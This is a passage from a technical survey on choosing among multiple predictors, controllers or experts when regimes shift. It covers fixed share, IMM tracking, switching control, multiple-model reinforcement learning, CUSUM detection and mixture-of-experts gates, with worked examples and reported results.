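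One of Magill's examples was a receiver that an enemy might be jamming. He assigned jamming a probability of only 1/11, yet the adaptive filter had a much lower error than a filter designed for no jamming. He also proved that the responsibility of the true process converges to one if the processes are ergodic, meaning roughly that all the statistics of each process can be estimated from one long enough record of it.

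With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, this recursion is exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/2, and it is just as slow to detect a change after a long stay in one regime. That slowness is appropriate under Magill's assumption that the active regime never changes.

### A regime that can change

An aircraft may fly straight, turn, then fly straight again, so radar tracking needs a model in which the regime can change. The usual choice is a *hidden Markov chain*, in which the regime switches from $i$ to $j$ at each step with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$ and can't be observed directly. The exact solution requires a separate Kalman filter, the standard recursive method for estimating quantities such as position and speed from noisy measurements, for every possible history of regimes. With two regimes, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps.

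Blom and Bar-Shalom (1988), in *The Interacting Multiple Model Algorithm for Systems with Markovian Switching Coefficients*, avoided this growth by merging histories at a well-chosen moment in each cycle. Their method, usually called the IMM, keeps one filter per regime. In the notation above, and following the steps in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024), a cycle runs as follows:

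1. Before the measurement arrives, compute the probability that regime $j$ is now active, $\bar\rho_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,\rho_i$.
2. Start filter $j$ from an average of all the filters' last estimates, giving filter $i$ the weight $p_{ij}\rho_i/\bar\rho_j$. This is the probability that regime $i$ was active a step ago if regime $j$ is active now.
3. Let each filter predict the measurement, record the density $\Lambda_j$ it gave to the actual value, and update its estimate.
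4. Compute the new responsibilities, $\rho_j=\Lambda_j\bar\rho_j\big/\sum_i\Lambda_i\bar\rho_i$.

The output is the average of the filters' estimates, weighted by responsibility. If a filter models a turn while the aircraft flies straight, its estimate of position and speed becomes inaccurate, and the second step corrects it with information from the more accurate filters. Fixed predictors with no memory, as in the running example, don't need that step.

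Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom recall in *IMM Estimator in Multisensor Multitarget Tracking for Air Traffic Control* that colleagues at the Dutch aerospace laboratory first thought the research was esoteric. They changed their minds when a tracker with four regimes (steady flight, change of speed, left turn and right turn) did remarkably well on live radar data. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, then built its tracking system on the same design, and 43 of its member states now use it.

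The user has to supply the IMM's switching probabilities. *Tracking shocked dust* (2011) applies the IMM to dust particles in a plasma, with separate regimes for before, during and after a shock wave. Probabilities that favour fast switching lower the peak error during the disturbance but raise the error in quiet periods.

### Fixed share as a hidden Markov chain

Fixed share, which Koolen and van Erven describe as a hidden Markov model, does the same calculation as steps 1 and 4. If the regime stays the same with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise moves to one of the other $N-1$ regimes with equal probability, step 1 is the sharing rule with share $\alpha$. If we score each predictor by its *log loss*, $\ell_j=-\ln p(y\mid j)$, then $\Lambda_j=e^{-\ell_j}$, and the formula for the new responsibilities in step 4 is the exponential update with a learning rate of 1. Herbster and Warmuth's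 weights are therefore the probabilities of the regimes in a chain that changes state with probability $\alpha$. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) classes fixed share with $\alpha=0$, which is Magill's case, as a Bayesian mixture.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so the correspondence holds for the running example at a rate of 1/2. An observer who believes that regimes last 100 steps on average would recover in the same way as shown earlier for a share of 0.01.

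The two approaches therefore differ less in their arithmetic than in how they interpret the weights. Herbster and Warmuth treat the weights as a device whose regret bound holds on any sequence, while Blom and Bar-Shalom treat them as probabilities, which are only as good as the assumed noise and switching rates. The probabilistic approach lets a user build knowledge about the regimes into the Markov chain. Suppose there are ten regimes and regime A is always followed by regime B. Fixed share gives B a ninth of the weight that A releases, while a chain that encodes the rule gives B all of it. This saves $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, which is about one step of evidence at $d=2$ and four steps at $d=1$.

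### Switching controllers

In control, each model usually comes with its own controller, and engineers have tended to pick one. Narendra and Balakrishnan (1997), in *Adaptive control using multiple models*, describe intelligent control as recognising which environment is in force and serving it appropriately. Their switching rule gives every model $i$ an index built from its prediction errors $e_i$. In discrete time it is

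$$J_i(t)=a\,e_i(t)^2+b\sum_{s\le t}\lambda^{\,t-s}\,e_i(s)^2 ,$$

and the controller of the model with the smallest index acts. The constant $a$ sets the importance of the latest error, $b$ that of the record, and $\lambda$ how fast the record fades. Others average the squared errors over a fixed window, as *Abstraction and control techniques for non-stationary scheduling problems* (2009) does for a computer's task scheduler.

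Control usually provides only bandit feedback, since only one controller acts at a time. Pairing each controller with a model avoids this, because every model can forecast how the machine will respond to the command it actually received. Scoring the models therefore gives full feedback, which can then guide the choice of controller. This assumes that the model with the best forecasts is paired with the best controller.

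A rule that always follows the smallest index may flip back and forth when two indices are close, and rapid switching can make the system unstable even if every controller is stable on its own. Landau and Karimi, in *Adaptive Control Chapter 13*, describe two remedies. A *dwell time* forbids switching for a set period after the last switch. Too short a period may make the system unstable, and too long a period hurts performance. *Hysteresis* keeps the current controller until its index exceeds the smallest one by a factor of $1+h$. This reacts quickly to large errors but ignores small ones, so the system may keep a slightly inferior controller indefinitely.

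In the running example with $d=2$, $a=0$, $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the expected indices after a long stay in regime A are 10 for predictor A and 50 for predictor B. After a change to regime B, predictor B's index falls below predictor A's at the seventh step. Hysteresis with $h=0.5$ delays the switch to the tenth step, and the three extra steps add 12 to the squared error. If the noise standard deviation also doubled to 2, both indices would be 30 higher and the switch would come at the sixteenth step. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) tests choices of this kind on a flexible transmission, for which engineers had identified thirteen models under different loads.

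Classical theory guarantees that such a system eventually settles if the dwell time is long enough, but it does not establish how long finding the right controller takes. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) gives a figure for linear systems. Its algorithm runs one of $N$ controllers for a fixed number of steps and then scores it on two tests. The first test reconstructs the system's state at the start of the episode from the first few measurements, simulates the rest under the controller's own model, and marks the controller as destabilising if the last measurement is too far from the simulation. Reconstructing the starting state avoids penalising the current controller when an earlier one has left the system far from its target. The second test checks whether the model fits the data.

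The algorithm favours controllers with high average scores, adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and then commits to the one it has used most. It finds the matching controller in a number of steps of order $N\log^2N$, compared with $N^2$ for the same researchers' earlier method. The result assumes that the true system is in the collection and does not change, so it bounds the time needed to identify a regime but not the time needed to detect a change.

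### Responsibility in reinforcement learning

The methods so far start with good models. Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a system could learn the models and divide the regimes among them at the same time. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its actions by trial and error so as to collect more reward. Their method, known as MMRL, consists of modules, each with a model that predicts the next state of the environment and a controller that chooses actions. For continuous states, with $e_{i,t}$ the error of module $i$'s prediction, the responsibility is a *softmax*, a formula that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to one:

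$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{e^{-e_{i,t}^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-e_{j,t}^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

A small width $\sigma$ gives nearly all the responsibility to the best module, and a large one spreads it evenly. The responsibilities weight the modules' predictions and actions, and scale how much each module learns from the current step. A module that predicted badly therefore learns little from data that belong to another regime. This is one way to address the problem Koolen and van Erven raised, that experts learn from segments to which they are not suited.

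A choice based only on the latest error would flip constantly, so at each step Doya and colleagues raise the previous responsibility to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the new likelihood. The old log-responsibility is thus multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step, and the result is again a softmax, now of the discounted sum $\sum_s\lambda^s e_{i,t-s}^2$. These are in effect the discounted exponential weights of online learning, with a learning rate of $1/(2\sigma^2)$.

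For the running example with $d=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the wrong predictor has the higher responsibility on 31% of steps without memory. This falls to about 7% with $\lambda=0.8$, the value used in one of the experiments below. At that value, the old predictor's lead takes about three steps to disappear after a regime change.

The first experiment was a hunting game on a 7-by-7 grid whose edges wrap around. In each trial the prey moved steadily in one of four diagonal directions, chosen at random. The hunter received 10 points for a catch and lost 1 for each step. Doya and colleagues compared MMRL with ordinary Q-learning, which learns one table of the long-run value of each action, and with a modular form of Q-learning that selects modules by their errors in predicting value. Over ten simulation runs, MMRL came close to the smallest possible number of steps per catch, because each of its four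 modules had specialised in one direction of movement. Modular Q-learning did no better than the single table, and in most runs its modules had not separated the four kinds of prey. The original version of modular Q-learning relied on an explicit signal of the change in context, which Doya and colleagues removed so that both modular methods faced the same task.

The second task was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to rock it back and forth first. When the pendulum's properties stayed constant, two modules with linear models divided the movement between them. One pushed the pendulum away from the bottom, and the other took over near the top and balanced it. This sequence followed from which model was predicting better and was not programmed in advance. With eight modules, learning was slower and more variable than with two, though still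 much faster than with a single controller.

Doya and colleagues then changed the pendulum. Four modules trained for 50 trials on one pendulum, then for 150 trials on that pendulum alternating with a much longer and lighter one. At first the modules kept adjusting to each change, so the system could not swing up the new pendulum and did worse on the old one too. After about 80 trials, the models began to specialise in one pendulum or the other, and the system succeeded on both.

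This outcome occurred in 6 of the 10 runs. In the other 4, the modules divided the task badly during the first phase. Three modules specialised in one region, either the top or the bottom of the swing, and the fourth covered the other region alone. After the 150 changing trials, these runs had reached the same specialisation as the other 6. The initial division thus depended on random starting values, and it recovered because every module kept some share of the learning. A bad initial division can arise when a selector also trains its predictors, but not when it chooses among predictors that are already trained.

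### Hard selection and new models

da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, took the opposite approach to both choices. Their method, RL-CD, uses one model at a time, and it starts with a single model and adds others when it needs them. Each model $m$ predicts both the next state and the reward. After each step it receives a quality score $q_m$, which is high if both predictions were good and which counts for more in situations the model has met often. A running average, the *quality trace*, smooths the scores:

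$$E_m\leftarrow E_m+\kappa\,(q_m-E_m),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how quickly the trace follows new scores. The model with the highest trace is active, and it alone learns and determines the actions. If even the highest trace falls below a threshold $E_{\min}$, the method concludes that the regime is new and creates a fresh model.

The threshold and the trace have to suit each other. Suppose the right model always scores 1 and the wrong one 0, with $\kappa=0.1$. After a long stay in one regime and a change to another known one, the old model's trace decays while the other's rises, and they cross at the seventh step, when the higher is only about 0.52. With a threshold of 0.6, the method would create an unnecessary duplicate at every return to a familiar regime. A low threshold avoids the duplicates, but the nearest existing model then handles a truly new regime for longer and learns from data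 from the wrong regime.

RL-CD performed better than two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in both a simple changing environment and a noisy one. In principle, hard selection should make the models specialise faster than MMRL's soft selection does, because a single model gets all the learning from each step. But noise should do more harm, because after a misleading run of errors the wrong model gets the whole update instead of part of it. Each regime also has to last longer than the delay in the trace, which was seven steps in the illustration above, or the right model never takes over.

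The case for soft selection is strongest while the models are still poor. Doya and colleagues argue that when models start with little prior knowledge, the first division of the task is far from ideal, and hard competition can make it permanent. Once the models are good, a soft selector's responsibilities are close to 0 or 1 most of the time, so soft and hard selection differ mainly in the few steps after a change. In Doya and colleagues' pendulum experiments, $\sigma$ starts high and falls along with the average prediction error, so selection gradually shifts from soft to hard.

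### Which error should decide

The hunting game also compared two error signals for selecting modules. MMRL used errors in predicted states, and the modular Q-learner used errors in predicted value, the total future reward discounted for delay. Doya and colleagues suggest that value was the poorer guide because a distant prey has nearly the same value whichever way it is moving. Its direction, however, is visible in a single step at any distance.

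State errors have a blind spot of their own. Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues (2012), in *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments*, gave a pendulum two goals, leaning left or leaning right, and two kinds of physics, with and without wind. The goal changes the reward but not the motion, so a selector that watches the motion cannot detect it. MMRL's modules separated wind from calm, though imperfectly, and did not separate the goals. The alternative, MOSAIC-MR, selected each controller by its *temporal-difference error*, the mismatch between a controller's prediction of future reward and what the next step implies. The average final rewards over ten runs were:

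| Goal and physics | Selection by state errors (MMRL) | Selection by value errors (MOSAIC-MR) | One controller throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, calm | −2.8 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Right, calm | 6.4 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Left, wind | −1.3 | 5.7 | −0.6 |
| Right, wind | −0.4 | 6.0 | −0.8 |

MMRL's one good result came at the expense of its performance on the opposite goal. In three of the four settings it scored below the single controller or within half a point of it, so a bank whose selector misses the relevant change may be little better than a single controller. MOSAIC-MR again scored higher than MMRL in all four settings of a second task, where the change had a more natural cause. Two agents pushed the same pendulum, and one of them changed its goal whenever it grew tired. The other could not observe that goal and had to infer it.

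Selection by value errors worked here, although it had failed in the hunting game. The two experiments differ in what was learned beforehand. Sugimoto and colleagues trained separate predictors of reward and of motion on random actions before training the controllers. They computed the value errors from those predictions, which reduces the noise, averaged them over time, and favoured controllers that had often been paired with the current reward and motion in the past. Doya and colleagues' Q-learner had to discover the regimes from value alone. Value errors can therefore work as a signal if a more direct one has already largely separated the regimes.

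RL-CD avoids the blind spot by scoring predictions of reward and state together, and it distinguished the four settings in Sugimoto and colleagues' test. It still scored lower than MOSAIC-MR. RL-CD ties each controller to one reward model and one motion model, so covering every combination of four reward models and four motion models takes 16 controllers. Modelling the pendulum's motion also took different models near the top and near the bottom, so the method switched controllers mid-swing when the regime had not changed. With only four controllers, its results differed widely between goals.

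Suppose a bank of predictors only forecasts electricity demand. A selector scored on forecast errors cannot detect a change in the cost of supplying too much or too little electricity, although that change might make a different forecast better to act on.

### Detecting the change first

All the rules above compare predictors at every step. An alternative is to watch for a change, do nothing until there is enough evidence, and only then ask which regime has begun. The standard tool is the *CUSUM* test, short for cumulative sum. For a known current regime A and a known alternative B, it adds up the evidence for B and never lets the total fall below zero:

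$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid B)}{p(y_t\mid A)}\right),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. In the running example each step adds $(\ell_A-\ell_B)/2$. Suppose predictor A forecasts 20, predictor B forecasts 22, the threshold is 5 nats, and the regime changes after the third outcome.

| Outcome | Active regime | Evidence for B (nats) | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | A | −1.0 | 0 |
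| 21.3 | A | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20.4 | A | −1.2 | 0 |
| 22.4 | B | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| 21.9 | B | +1.8 | 4.6 |
| 22.6 | B | +3.2 | 7.8 |

The alarm comes at the third step of the new regime. The floor at zero acts like the share in fixed share, since both stop a long stable period from building up a lead that later evidence would have to undo. A share of 0.01 caps that lead at 4.6 nats, so with two predictors, CUSUM with a threshold of about 4.6 would react about as fast. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

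*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (Naghdi and Baheri, 2026) combines this test with a memory of past regimes. At each round, a learner sees some information, chooses one of several actions and observes only that action's reward. *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over how each action's reward depends on the information, draws one sample from each distribution and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the samples. Data from an older regime would mislead the learner, so the usual remedies are to discount old data, keep only a recent window or start again at intervals. All three also discard what the learner knew about a regime that will return.

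Their method keeps a separate set of distributions for each regime and applies CUSUM to the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. When the test raises an alarm, the method scores each stored regime by the probability it gives to the most recent observations. If the best score is above a threshold, the method resumes from that regime's stored distributions. Otherwise it opens a new regime. The threshold has the same purpose as $E_{\min}$ in RL-CD, but the method checks it only after an alarm.

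In the test, three regimes recurred over 2,000 rounds with five actions. The average regret, here the reward lost compared with always taking the best action, was as follows over ten runs:

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Detect the change and reload the stored regime | 57.6 |
| Restart every 400 rounds | 140.6 |
| Keep only the last 200 rounds | 319.6 |
| Discount old data | 377.8 |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 477.1 |

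The median detection delay was under 15 rounds. None of the competitors detected changes, so the table does not separate the benefit of detecting a change from that of remembering the regime. Including a competitor that restarted from scratch at each alarm would have separated the two. Memory does seem to account for part of the gain, because the regret within each segment dropped sharply when a regime came back.

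Unlike the two-regime version of CUSUM, monitoring a squared error requires no model of what comes next, so it can react to a regime that the learner has never met. But squared error, like any single error rate, also rises when the outcomes merely become noisier. The second stage offers some protection, since the current regime would probably still score best among the stored ones. But noise lowers every score, and if the best score fell below the threshold, the learner would open a new regime and relearn what it already knew.

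## Choosing the predictor from the input

All the selectors described so far respond only after errors occur, but the input sometimes shows a change sooner. A robot's camera detects a staircase before the foot reaches the first step, and a calendar marks a public holiday before anyone measures demand. A gate uses such information to weight the predictors before any outcome arrives.

In the running example with $d=2$, recovery under fixed share with $\alpha=0.01$ adds about 9 to the squared error at each regime change. A gate that always recognised the regime would add nothing, but a real gate can pick the wrong predictor at any time, not only after a change. If it does so on 5% of steps, it adds an average of 0.2 per step, or 9 over 45 steps. On these figures, the gate does better than error-based weights only when regimes last less than about 45 steps. Delays in the outcomes raise this break-even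 length. If every outcome arrived ten steps late, fixed share would keep the old weights for ten more steps, adding 3.92 at each, and the break-even length would rise to about 240 steps.

Gates can be accurate on familiar inputs. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026) describes a humanoid robot with five experts, for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles. Its gate, a small neural network trained on the true terrain labels in simulation, identified the terrain correctly in 97.1% of held-out cases. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) presents a legged robot whose gate blends experts according to the terrain it perceives. The robot completed a course combining several kinds of terrain in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 73.3% for a system that switched outright between separately trained experts and 53.3% for a single policy distilled from the experts. The best system also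 trained its experts jointly, so the gate explains only part of its advantage.

### Training the gate and the experts together

The usual way to train a gate and its experts jointly comes from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They started from the problem that a single network learns slowly when it has to perform several tasks, because the weight changes for one task disturb the others. In their design each expert is a small network, and a gating network that sees the same input $x$ produces a score $s_i(x)$ for each expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

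$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}} .$$

The training loss determines whether the experts specialise. If it penalises the error of the blended forecast, $(y-\sum_i g_i f_i)^2$, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, and many experts take part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the weights as the probabilities of using each expert alone. For a single outcome $y$, their loss is

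$$L=-\ln\sum_i g_i(x)\,e^{-(y-f_i)^2/2} .$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the outcome if it comes from expert $i$ with probability $g_i$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to that expert's forecast. Gradient descent on this loss depends on the quantity

$$h_i=\frac{g_i(x)\,e^{-(y-f_i)^2/2}}{\sum_j g_j(x)\,e^{-(y-f_j)^2/2}},$$

which is the expert's responsibility, with the gate's weight as the prior probability. Training moves expert $i$'s forecast towards the outcome in proportion to $h_i(y-f_i)$, and it moves the gate's score for that expert in proportion to $h_i-g_i$.

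If the gate gives two experts equal weight and their errors on one case are 1 and 3, their responsibilities are 98% and 2%, and their forecasts move by amounts proportional to 0.98 and 0.05. The better expert learns about 18 times as fast, and the gate raises that expert's score for similar inputs. When a similar input returns, the better expert has more weight and receives an even larger share of the learning. This feedback divides the inputs among the experts without any labels. A simpler loss, the average of the experts' squared errors weighted by the gate, favours the worse expert early in training. In this example, the worse expert would learn three times as fast because its error is three times as large.

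Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recognising four vowels from two acoustic frequencies, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of very simple experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the training data. One expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, and one or two others learned to separate the other pair. With either four or eight experts, all but two or three ended with a weight of practically zero.

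The responsibility $h_i$ depends on the outcome, so the system can compute it during training but not when it makes a forecast. The forecast therefore relies on $g_i$ alone, with no correction if the gate is wrong.

Many large language models use a mixture of experts inside the network, where a linear router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, which limits the computation per token. These sub-networks are not predictors for separate regimes. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) traces their specialisation to the geometry of the model's internal representations, and *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the sub-networks show little preference for whole subject domains.

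### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to a gate is that it is also a trained model, so the shift that degrades the predictors can degrade the gate too. Its weights always sum to one, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. They may even become more concentrated on one predictor as inputs move further from that data. If a gate's scores are proportional to the input, doubling the input doubles the gap between the scores, and a 90% weight on one predictor becomes nearly 99%. An outcome shift can make a gate choose the wrong predictor even on familiar inputs, as the French lockdown would have done with a gate that used only the date and temperature. Tong and colleagues avoided these problems by weighting their driving predictors using online errors alone.

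*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) tested a gate on unfamiliar video-streaming networks. A streaming player has to choose the quality of each short chunk of video before it knows how fast the chunk will download. The experts were three neural policies trained on 3G networks and two hand-designed controllers, RobustMPC and FDASH. The gate was a small neural network, also trained on 3G data, that predicted how well each expert would do. The score rewards picture quality and penalises stalls and changes in quality.

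| Networks | Gate trained on 3G | RobustMPC alone | Best expert for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 3G datasets from training | 1.548 | 1.368 | 1.587 |
| 4G | 1.818 | 2.766 | 2.766 |
| 5G | 3.763 | 3.808 | 4.026 |
| Wi-Fi | 0.638 | 2.156 | 2.156 |
| Another 3G dataset | −0.495 | −0.592 | −0.130 |
| Average over all nine | 1.496 | 1.664 | 1.861 |

The last row shows that the bank could help, since choosing the best expert for each dataset beat the best single expert by 0.2. But the gate did worse overall than RobustMPC alone, and on Wi-Fi it scored below four of the five experts. The fifth, FDASH, scored −13.5 there, so the gate probably assigned it some of the chunks.

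When the gate was retrained for each new network, all 24 retrained versions scored higher on the newest network, but each scored lower on at least one of the original 3G datasets. He and Liu had more success with a short list of if-then rules for choosing the expert, which a large language model rewrote for each new network. They accepted a rewrite only if a simulation showed a higher average score and no network's score fell more than 0.01 below its previous best. The rules reached an average score of 1.794. The method needs 16 recorded episodes from each new network, so it can repair a gate after a shift but does not make it reliable beforehand.

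A gate can also fail on familiar data if the input lacks the necessary information. In *GEMINUS*, Wan, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a driving system with one expert for each of five situations: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. They trained the gate on situation labels. On validation data it identified the situation correctly in 68% of cases overall. It was right in more than 90% of overtaking and traffic-sign cases, which have obvious visual cues, but in 2.9% of giving-way cases. Only 3.2% of the dataset showed giving way, and the single front camera could not see vehicles approaching from behind. Some cases belonged to two categories, so the true overall accuracy may be higher than 68%.

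Wan and colleagues added a sixth expert, trained on all the data, which takes over when the gate's uncertainty is 0.5 or more. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the gate's weights divided by its largest possible value. The complete system succeeded on 83 of 220 simulated routes, compared with 71 without the sixth expert, 68 for a single model, and 64 for an ordinary mixture of experts without situation labels. The gain from the sixth expert may be somewhat overstated, because they tuned the threshold on the same benchmark.

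A fallback triggered by uncertainty relies on the gate's weights being more even when it is wrong. For the humanoid robot's gate, discarding the least confident tenth of its decisions raised accuracy only from 97.1% to 97.2%. The discarded decisions contained about 13% of the mistakes, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth, so this fallback would have caught few of that gate's errors.

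How much accuracy a gate loses on unfamiliar data depends on the kind of shift. *LLM Router* (2026) studies a gate that chooses which language model should answer a question. After training on science and engineering questions, the gate lost 0.74 percentage points of accuracy on humanities and social science questions. It lost 11.43 points when the training data left out all questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025) trained a model on simulations of physical systems, and the model's gate then classified data from two systems absent from training with 100% accuracy. This result shows that the gate can tell the two systems apart, but not which expert will predict a new system best.

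### Combining the input with the errors

A person lifting a box that looks heavy prepares a strong pull before touching it, then eases off if the box turns out to be light. Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001), in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, built a model of movement that uses both sources of information. Each of its modules has a predictor of the arm's next state and a controller. It also has a small network that turns a sensory cue $z_t$, such as the shape of the object, into a prior probability $\pi_i(z_t)$ that the module suits the situation. Once the arm's actual state $y_t$ is known, the model combines this prior with the likelihood from the prediction errors:

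$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_i(z_t)\,p(y_t\mid i)}{\sum_j \pi_j(z_t)\,p(y_t\mid j)} .$$

This is the same calculation as $h_i$ in the mixture of experts, but MOSAIC keeps doing it while the system is in use. As in MMRL, the responsibilities weight both the controllers' commands and the modules' learning. The cue network also learns to predict these responsibilities, so the prior it gives for a cue comes to match the responsibilities calculated once the errors are known.

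In the simulations, an arm followed a path while holding one of three objects that differed in mass, damping and stiffness, and the object changed every five seconds. Each object had its own visual shape. After 200 trials, Haruno and colleagues paired the shape of the lightest object (1 kg) with the dynamics of the heaviest (8 kg). Before the movement, this shape activated the module for the lightest object. Soon after the movement started, the prediction errors outweighed the visual cue, and the module for the heaviest object took over. *Multiple Paired Forward-Inverse Models for Human Motor Learning and Control*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, relates this to the size-weight illusion, in which people misjudge an object's weight because of its size. In that paper's simulation, the cue network eventually learned the new pairing.

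In the running example, suppose regime B is active and predictors A and B forecast 20 and 22, but the cue gives regime A a probability of 0.9. The first forecast is then 20.2, close to the wrong predictor's. The prior odds of 9 to 1 favour A by 2.2 nats, and the evidence from the forecast errors has to exceed this before B gets more weight than A. The table uses the three outcomes from regime B in the earlier CUSUM example.

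| Outcome | Evidence for B (nats) | Weight on B if the cue counts once and errors accumulate | Weight on B if the cue counts at every step with only the latest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | – | 10% | 10% |
| 22.4 | 2.8 | 65% | 65% |
| 21.9 | 1.8 | 92% | 40% |
| 22.6 | 3.2 | 99.6% | 73% |

The third column treats the cue as one piece of evidence, and the errors outweigh it after two or three steps. The last column follows the basic version of MOSAIC, which uses only the current error, so a cue that stays on view favours the wrong regime at every step. An average step gives 2 nats for B, which is less than the cue's 2.2 for A, so the wrong predictor would have the larger weight on about 54% of steps for as long as the cue remained. Accumulating the errors while multiplying in the same cue at every step would be worse, because it would count one observation repeatedly and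 A's lead would grow by an average of 0.2 nats per step.

MOSAIC corrected its mistake quickly in the simulation, probably because a predictor for a 1 kg object makes very large errors with an 8 kg one. Users of the basic version set the width $\sigma$ by hand. A small $\sigma$ also speeds up corrections but causes more needless switching. Haruno and colleagues occasionally saw the wrong module briefly activate even after careful tuning.

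Their second version carries evidence forward through a hidden Markov chain, as the IMM does, and estimates $\sigma$ from the data. When the object changed every 200 steps, its error was 44% or 32% of the basic version's, depending on how far the starting values were from the truth. When the object changed every 50 steps, the second version was 3% or 15% worse. It also handled a new object, whose properties lay between those of four known objects, with an error comparable to that for familiar objects. The modules' average responsibilities were close to the proportions of the four known objects that would reproduce the new one. Haruno and colleagues expected worse results for objects outside that range.

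*Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a learned gate's score for each expert by a measure of that expert's recent accuracy. In its test, two of four experts swapped noise levels halfway through, while the input distribution stayed the same. The accuracy measure reflected the swap after 20 steps. The final loss was 0.073, compared with 0.154 for a gate that used the input alone. An input-only gate is weakest in this kind of shift, where only the experts' reliability changes.

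### Detecting a shift and identifying it

To choose an expert, a gate has to detect that conditions have changed and identify which change occurred. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, examined these two tasks separately. The main test was walker-walk, in which a controller uses camera images to move a simulated two-legged figure. The controller had trained only with the normal body. When Zhao made the torso three or five times heavier, the return (the total reward over an episode) fell to about 26. Doubling the damping hardly affected the same controller, which scored 976.

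Zhao kept this controller unchanged and added a small expert for each known shift. The system works as follows:

1. A frozen encoder, a neural network whose weights no longer change, turns a short sequence of observations into a vector.
2. A gate compares the vector with the average vector for normal conditions and for each known shift, and picks the nearest.
3. If the nearest is the normal one, the base controller acts alone. Otherwise the expert for that shift adds a correction to the base controller's action.

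Each expert learned from pairs of actions in the shifted environment, one associated with a better result than the other. Training moved the corrected action towards the better one and away from the worse one. Pairs with a small difference in return produced no consistent improvement, so Zhao switched to pairs from segments with a larger difference. The table gives the resulting change in return compared with the base controller, averaged over 30 matched runs in each of two separate tests.

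| Condition | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal torso | +4.68 | −3.64 |
| Torso three times heavier | +5.25 | +6.91 |
| Torso five times heavier | +5.95 | +8.08 |

The four gains with a heavier torso are statistically significant, but the two changes with the normal torso are not. In the second test, the experts still worked without retraining when the same shift returned. The gains are a fifth to a third of the base controller's return under the shift, but they recover only about 1% of the return lost to the extra weight.

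The alternatives lowered the return much more in normal conditions. Directly fine-tuning the controller lowered it by 20.1 in the first test and by 49.7 in the second. A single global correction with no gate lowered it by 409.9 and brought only modest gains under shift. A coarse gate partly improved performance under shift but lowered the normal return by 40.1. The gate's clearest benefit in these experiments was therefore avoiding unnecessary corrections.

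Random gating did surprisingly well with the heavier torsos. Zhao rejected it because it has no principled rule for assigning experts, but its performance suggests that picking the right expert contributed little to the gains. The encoder's vectors support this. The average vectors for the two heavy torsos were 5.0 apart, while each was more than 20 from the normal one. The gate therefore received similar vectors for the two shifts, and their experts may have learned similar corrections.

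Zhao then measured how well the encoder's vectors support each task, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC for separating normal from shifted conditions was at least 0.99 on both walker-walk and cheetah-run, a second simulated task with a running figure. The detector, which had learned only what normal conditions look like, identified more than 95% of cases for every shift in the test, including previously unseen torso weights, with false alarms in 5% of normal cases.

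Eight methods for separating known shifts from new ones reached AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.67. On walker-walk, the vectors within one shift were spread over a distance about eight times the gap between shifts. Because very different methods all failed, Zhao attributes the problem to the encoder, which does not represent the physical cause of a change distinctly enough. The gate can therefore detect that a situation is abnormal, but not whether the bank has an expert for it.

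Letting the gate apply no correction limits the harm when a shift is new. When Zhao lowered the friction, the gate without this option always applied a torso-weight expert, and the return fell by 23.2. With the option, the gate applied an expert in only 1.1% of cases, and the return fell by 8.1. With doubled damping, the option reduced the fall from 18.0 to 2.7. A torso of twice the normal weight was harder because it resembled the known shifts. The gate applied an expert in 70% of cases, and the return fell by 4.2.

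The method failed when Zhao cut the actuators' gear ratio to 0.3 of its normal value. Zhao trained an expert for this shift and had the gate choose only between normal and shifted, yet the expert lowered the return by 17.05 (p = 0.07). The base controller's return under this shift varied from about 15 in some episodes to about 90 in others, so the difference between a better and a worse action was mostly noise. Under a fivefold increase in gravity, which lowered the base controller's return more consistently, the method raised the return by 2.61 (p = 0.06).

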